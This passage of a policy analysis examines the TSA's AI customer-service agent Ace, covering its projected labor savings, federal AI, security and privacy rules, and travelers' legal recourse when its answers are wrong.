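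Whether representatives get more time for travelers with harder problems depends on how many representatives the TSA keeps paying. The same hours can't both count toward the $11 million saving and go to those travelers. A manager could split the hours between the two, but the forecast describes them as labor saved.

Complaints and requests for assistance would also make up a larger share of the remaining work. In fiscal 2022, they were 41% of the contacts that staff handled, and they would have been about 65% if Ace had taken 183,000 requests for information. Not all of those contacts are difficult. Most complaints that year concerned PreCheck, and some were caused by an incorrect date of birth or an invalid traveler number. But people with complaints are usually less pleasant to talk to than people asking whether they can bring shampoo, and staff would have fewer easy calls to give them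 a rest between the difficult ones.

Harder calls also take longer, which reduces the saving. If a request for information takes 6 minutes and everything else takes 12, removing the 183,000 easy contacts would cut contacts by 37% but hours of work by only 24%. The average contact would grow from about 9 minutes to 11. Multiplying the contacts avoided by the average cost of a contact would therefore overstate the saving by about half.

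None of this automatically raises pay above $20.23 an hour. Six companies bid for the Contact Center contract in 2023, and the next time it comes up, bidders will have to decide how many people they need and what kind of experience to pay for. If the TSA describes the work only by the number of calls, the cheapest bid will probably come from a company that assumes the calls are as easy as they used to be.

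## The federal rules that apply, and who answers for a wrong reply

Before travelers could use Ace, the TSA had to deal with federal rules on security, privacy and accessibility, and newer ones on AI. None of them sets a minimum accuracy for Ace's answers.

### Security authorization

To get a cloud service through FedRAMP, the provider documents how it protects data, including who can log in, how it encrypts files and how it would detect a break-in. An independent assessor tests those protections, and government officials review the results. The requirements get stricter as the possible damage from a breach increases. Agentforce received authorization at the High level, the strictest, in June 2025, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Deepens Its Footprint in Federal Modernization as USDOT Adopts Agentforce*.

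This process does not test the agent's answers to questions such as whether a 200 ml bottle of medicine may go in a carry-on bag, so an agent could give every traveler the wrong answer and still pass. Security does protect accuracy in one respect, because it helps keep out intruders who could edit the knowledge base and change what Ace tells everyone.

The TSA also has to authorize its own system, including the settings and user accounts it added to Salesforce's product. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and that law remains in force until December 2027.

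### The test for "high-impact" AI

The main rules on federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB told agencies to adopt AI faster and reserved the strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses.

The memorandum still appears to be in force. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, was applying the memorandum's categories in late August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). There is no sign that OMB has replaced it since.

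To apply the test to Ace, the TSA would first check that the memorandum covers it, which it does because it includes generative AI that a contractor builds for an agency. The memorandum excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so it would not cover a traditional menu chatbot that gave the same wrong answer.

Next, the TSA would compare Ace with OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, which includes detecting weapons and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. Ace doesn't detect weapons, and although it might tell a traveler how to bring an insulin pump through a checkpoint, it doesn't control the pump. Even for a listed use, the presumption applies only when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action.

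Even if Ace is not on the list, the TSA has to apply the general definition, which uses the same phrase. The decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something important, such as civil rights, access to critical government services, or health and safety. When a traveler arrives with the 200 ml bottle, the officer looks at it, perhaps tests it, and decides. As far as anyone has said publicly, the officer doesn't consult Ace, so Ace is probably not high-impact.

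The traveler's own decisions are a harder case because the definition covers "decisions or actions" without specifying whose. A parent who packs medicine in a checked bag because Ace said to has acted on its output, and losing the bag could affect a child's health. However, Vought ties the test to agency decisions in a footnote and again in the list of presumed uses, so it is more natural to read the definition as covering only those. On that reading, wrong answers about medicine would not by themselves make Ace high-impact, even if they occurred every day.

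Ace's classification could change if its job did. If it decided which travelers got help through TSA Cares, for example, it would affect access to a government service, and the TSA would have to determine whether that service is "critical". Ace could still fall into the category even if an employee approved each decision.

Agencies seem to read the high-impact test narrowly. FedScoop reported that the personnel office concluded that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, although OMB presumes that AI used in hiring decisions is. A service that gives packing advice is more clearly outside the category.

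An agency must test high-impact AI before launch, if necessary by sending it questions and inspecting the replies. It must also monitor the system's performance, train the people who operate it and offer those affected a timely human review. Before launch, the agency must complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone at the agency who did not help develop the system. The assessment covers costs and expected savings, so one for Ace would have put the $11 million forecast, or a better one, in an official document.

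Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the AI, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. For AI that isn't high-impact, OMB only encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions where feasible. An audit of Ace's answers would follow that advice, but M-25-21 doesn't require one.

Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, comes closer to regulating what Ace tells people. It requires language models in federal agencies to put accuracy first and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to Government Executive (2025). The memorandum grew out of President Trump's orders against "woke" AI and works largely through contracts and agency policies. It would still support requiring Ace to tell travelers when an officer might decide differently.

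### The public list of AI uses

OMB requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes the TSA's uses in its inventory. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an entry can include the system's purpose, vendor and start date, whether it involves personal information, and a link to any public privacy assessment. A full entry for Ace would fill several gaps in the public record.

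An individual entry for Ace seems a better choice than collective reporting, which OMB allows for some common uses. One of OMB's 20 examples, "searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system", sounds rather like Ace. But collective reporting is for widespread commercial products, and most of the examples are office tasks such as transcribing meetings. Ace has its own name and a public audience, and OMB tells agencies that are unsure to list the system.

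The edition of DHS's AI inventory due in January 2026 was supposed to include systems still in development. If the TSA was already acquiring Ace in December 2025, the inventory should have listed it. DHS updated the inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two changes at the TSA but doesn't mention Ace.

DHS deleted an entry called "AskTSA" without giving a reason. The entry was for a tool that had sorted questions and summarized customers' concerns for human employees since December 2024. Ace might have made that tool unnecessary, but the deletion alone is poor evidence of that.

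DHS also reclassified a TSA system called "Answer Engine" as high-impact. This is probably not Ace, although the name and the June 11 launch date would fit. FedScoop calls Answer Engine a screening tool, and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said it could lead to somebody being unable to travel. Identity Week mentions the "TSA Answer Engine" alongside the agency's AI innovation lab, but doesn't refer to Ace. If the two are the same system, DHS decided that Ace is high-impact after all.

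It is unclear whether Ace is listed in DHS's AI inventory, perhaps under another name. Its absence would not prove much about DHS's intentions, because the inventory has been unreliable. The department's inspector general found that the inventory initially omitted 66 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that DHS did not verify whether it had described each use correctly.

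Even a complete entry might not show how often Ace is wrong. OMB requires the fields on testing and monitoring only for high-impact systems, and those fields record whether testing took place but have no space for a score.

### Medical details and stored conversations

The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires an agency to assess privacy risks before it buys or develops a system that collects identifiable information from the public. The assessment should explain what the agency collects, who can see it and how it protects the information. If employees look up conversations by name or another personal identifier, the Privacy Act of 1974 also requires a public notice about the records. That law lets US citizens and permanent residents ask to see their own records and have them corrected.

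Both laws still apply, but it is unclear which assessment or notice covers Ace. Travelers might not realize that HIPAA, the main medical privacy law, normally doesn't protect a diagnosis they type into the chat. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors.

Vought recommends contract terms that stop vendors from using government data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. The TSA could reassure travelers by saying whether the Salesforce contract for Ace includes such terms.

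How long the TSA must keep a conversation depends partly on whether it is a federal record. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported new guidance on this question on August 28. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt or a reply is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business.

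The guidance mainly discusses employees who use AI for research, summaries and drafts, so the TSA has to adapt it to a service for the public. A conversation that Ace passes to staff is almost certainly a record, because employees use it to handle the case. A conversation that ends with Ace's reply is less certain to be one, but if the TSA stores it and later reads it to correct an article, that also looks like official business.

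A conversation that counts as a record doesn't have to be kept forever. Agencies may destroy "transitory" records when they no longer need them. The National Archives' general schedule for customer service records also allows agencies to destroy them a year after resolving the matter.

Deleting conversations quickly protects a parent who typed in a child's diagnosis, but it makes Ace harder to audit and makes it harder for a traveler to prove later what Ace said. The TSA could remove names and other identifying details early and keep the rest longer, which would help auditors without leaving a file on the child. Travelers who may want proof can take a screenshot during the conversation.

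### Disability access and languages

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their electronic services, including those they buy from vendors, accessible to people with disabilities. Travelers should be able to use Ace with a screen reader if they are blind, or with only a keyboard if they can't use a mouse. Section 504 of the same law bars agencies from excluding people from their programs because of a disability. These duties matter especially for Ace because many questions about medical devices will come from travelers with disabilities.

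Federal agencies now have a weaker duty to serve people with limited English. An executive order from 2000 required agencies to give them meaningful access to services, but President Trump revoked it in March 2025, in the order that made English the country's official language. Agencies may still offer other languages, so the TSA can provide Ace in Spanish.

M-25-21 presumes AI translation is high-impact if the responses are legally binding or the interaction directly informs an agency decision. Packing advice in Spanish probably meets neither condition, even if the translation leaves out the instruction to declare medicine.

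### What a traveler can do about a wrong answer

At the checkpoint, a screenshot of Ace's reply may help persuade an officer or a supervisor, but the officer still makes the final decision.

The traveler can complain to the TSA afterward. 商傳媒 reports that French, the manager who spoke about Ace's benefits, works in the office responsible for civil rights, the ombudsman and traveler engagement. The people who promote Ace may therefore work closely with those who hear complaints. That could help the TSA correct a bad article quickly, but a complainant might prefer more distance between the two groups.

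Getting money is much harder because US courts rarely bind the government to an employee's mistaken advice. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a local committee acting for a government insurer that they were reseeding winter wheat land with spring wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of it, the insurer refused to pay because its published regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

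The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the insurer, holding that people who deal with the government take the risk that its representative is exceeding his authority. Justice Robert Jackson objected that it was absurd to expect every farmer to know what was in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A traveler in a hurry could make much the same objection.

The mistake in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) looks even more like one an AI agent might make. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule, so he took on extra work and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court refused to order payment, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorized. The Court left open whether wrong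 advice could ever bind the government, but noted that it had reversed every ruling it had reviewed that said it did.

If Ace described an outdated identity rule and the traveler missed a flight as a result, a claim for the fare would face the same obstacles as Richmond's pension claim. Ace has no authority to change the TSA's rules, just as a Navy clerk had no authority to change Richmond's pension.

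Courts have been more sympathetic when the government tries to punish someone who followed official advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had the right to refuse. The TSA can fine people who bring weapons to a checkpoint. Although the fine is a civil penalty, not a conviction, a traveler whom Ace had wrongly told to bring the weapon would have a better argument against a fine than for compensation.

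The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits against the government, but it excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. The law is less settled when bad information leads to a physical injury, so a traveler injured by wrong advice about a medical device might have a stronger case than one who lost the price of a plane ticket.

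### Why the Air Canada ruling does not carry over

A Canadian case is the usual example of an organization paying for its chatbot's mistake. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said they could not, and the airline refused a refund.

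In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

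Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes. Moffatt was also a paying customer, and the tribunal relied on that commercial relationship in finding that the airline owed a duty of care. The decision comes from a small-claims body in another country, so no US court has to follow it. The TSA should still take responsibility for what Ace tells people, but doing so doesn't create a right to compensation.

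M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so it doesn't help the traveler either. A traveler who sued Salesforce would have no contract with the company and would have to show that it owed a duty of care to the people who use Ace. Federal contractors can also share some of the government's immunity when they follow its instructions. The TSA is more likely than a traveler to recover money from Salesforce over a wrong answer, under whatever terms the agency negotiated.

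### When a simple answer leaves something out

Many of these mistakes come from what Blank and Osofsky, the law professors who studied the tax agency's automated tools, call "simplexity." The government describes complex law as if it were simple, without simplifying the law itself. For example, an official explanation might present a disputed point as settled, or leave out an exception.

They argue that automation makes this worse. An answer from an online tool seems personal, arrives immediately and often has no qualifications, so people may trust it more than a general leaflet. But they usually can't hold the agency to it. People who can afford a professional adviser may learn about the exception anyway, while everyone else follows the simplified version. An airport example is "Put liquids over 100 ml in your checked bag", which is clear and quick but wrong for the parent with the medicine.

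One argument for Ace is that many people would otherwise get no answer. Few travelers will read security regulations before packing, and in the survey that French cited, 75% had used no TSA resources. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 also requires federal agencies to write clearly.

This reply is fairly convincing for airport questions. Most of the rules are simpler than tax law, and the answer "Yes, but declare it to the officer, who makes the final decision" is both plain and adequate. Blank and Osofsky's argument is strongest against answers that omit a condition like that one. It is weaker against automated answers in general, which they don't oppose.

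Their study led the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, to adopt non-binding recommendations in June 2022. The Conference encouraged agencies, particularly those that deal with many members of the public, to consider automated guidance while weighing the risk of oversimplifying the law. The table compares some of the recommended safeguards with what is public about Ace.

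| Recommended safeguard | What is public about Ace |
|---|---|
| A way to reach a human employee | Staff take complicated cases, but it is unclear whether a traveler can simply ask for one |
| Prompt updates and corrections | A central database supplies the guidance, with no public schedule or log of changes |
| A notice that the tool is not human | The TSA's vendor openly calls Ace an AI agent, but the wording travelers see is unclear |
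| A warning when the answer depends on the facts | The TSA's website notes that the officer decides, but it is unclear whether Ace repeats this |
| An explanation of how the agency stores and uses data | Unclear |
| A dated copy of the conversation for the user | Unclear |
| A public position on whether users may rely on the answers | Unclear |

Ace visibly has at least part of the first safeguard and some of what is needed for the second. The TSA may have others that it hasn't publicized, and anyone with access to Ace could check several of them in a few minutes.

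The Conference's recommendation that agencies publish a tool's programmed questions and responses doesn't fit Ace well, because a language model can write a new response each time. The TSA could instead publish the knowledge-base articles, with the date of each change. Outsiders could then spot an outdated rule before Ace repeated it, and a traveler could show which version of an article was current on the day of the conversation.

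The Conference also asked agencies to consider whether relying on a tool in good faith should protect people from penalties, and to announce what they decide. The TSA could promise not to fine a traveler for bringing an item that Ace had explicitly allowed, if the traveler had described it accurately. Officers could still keep the item off the plane.
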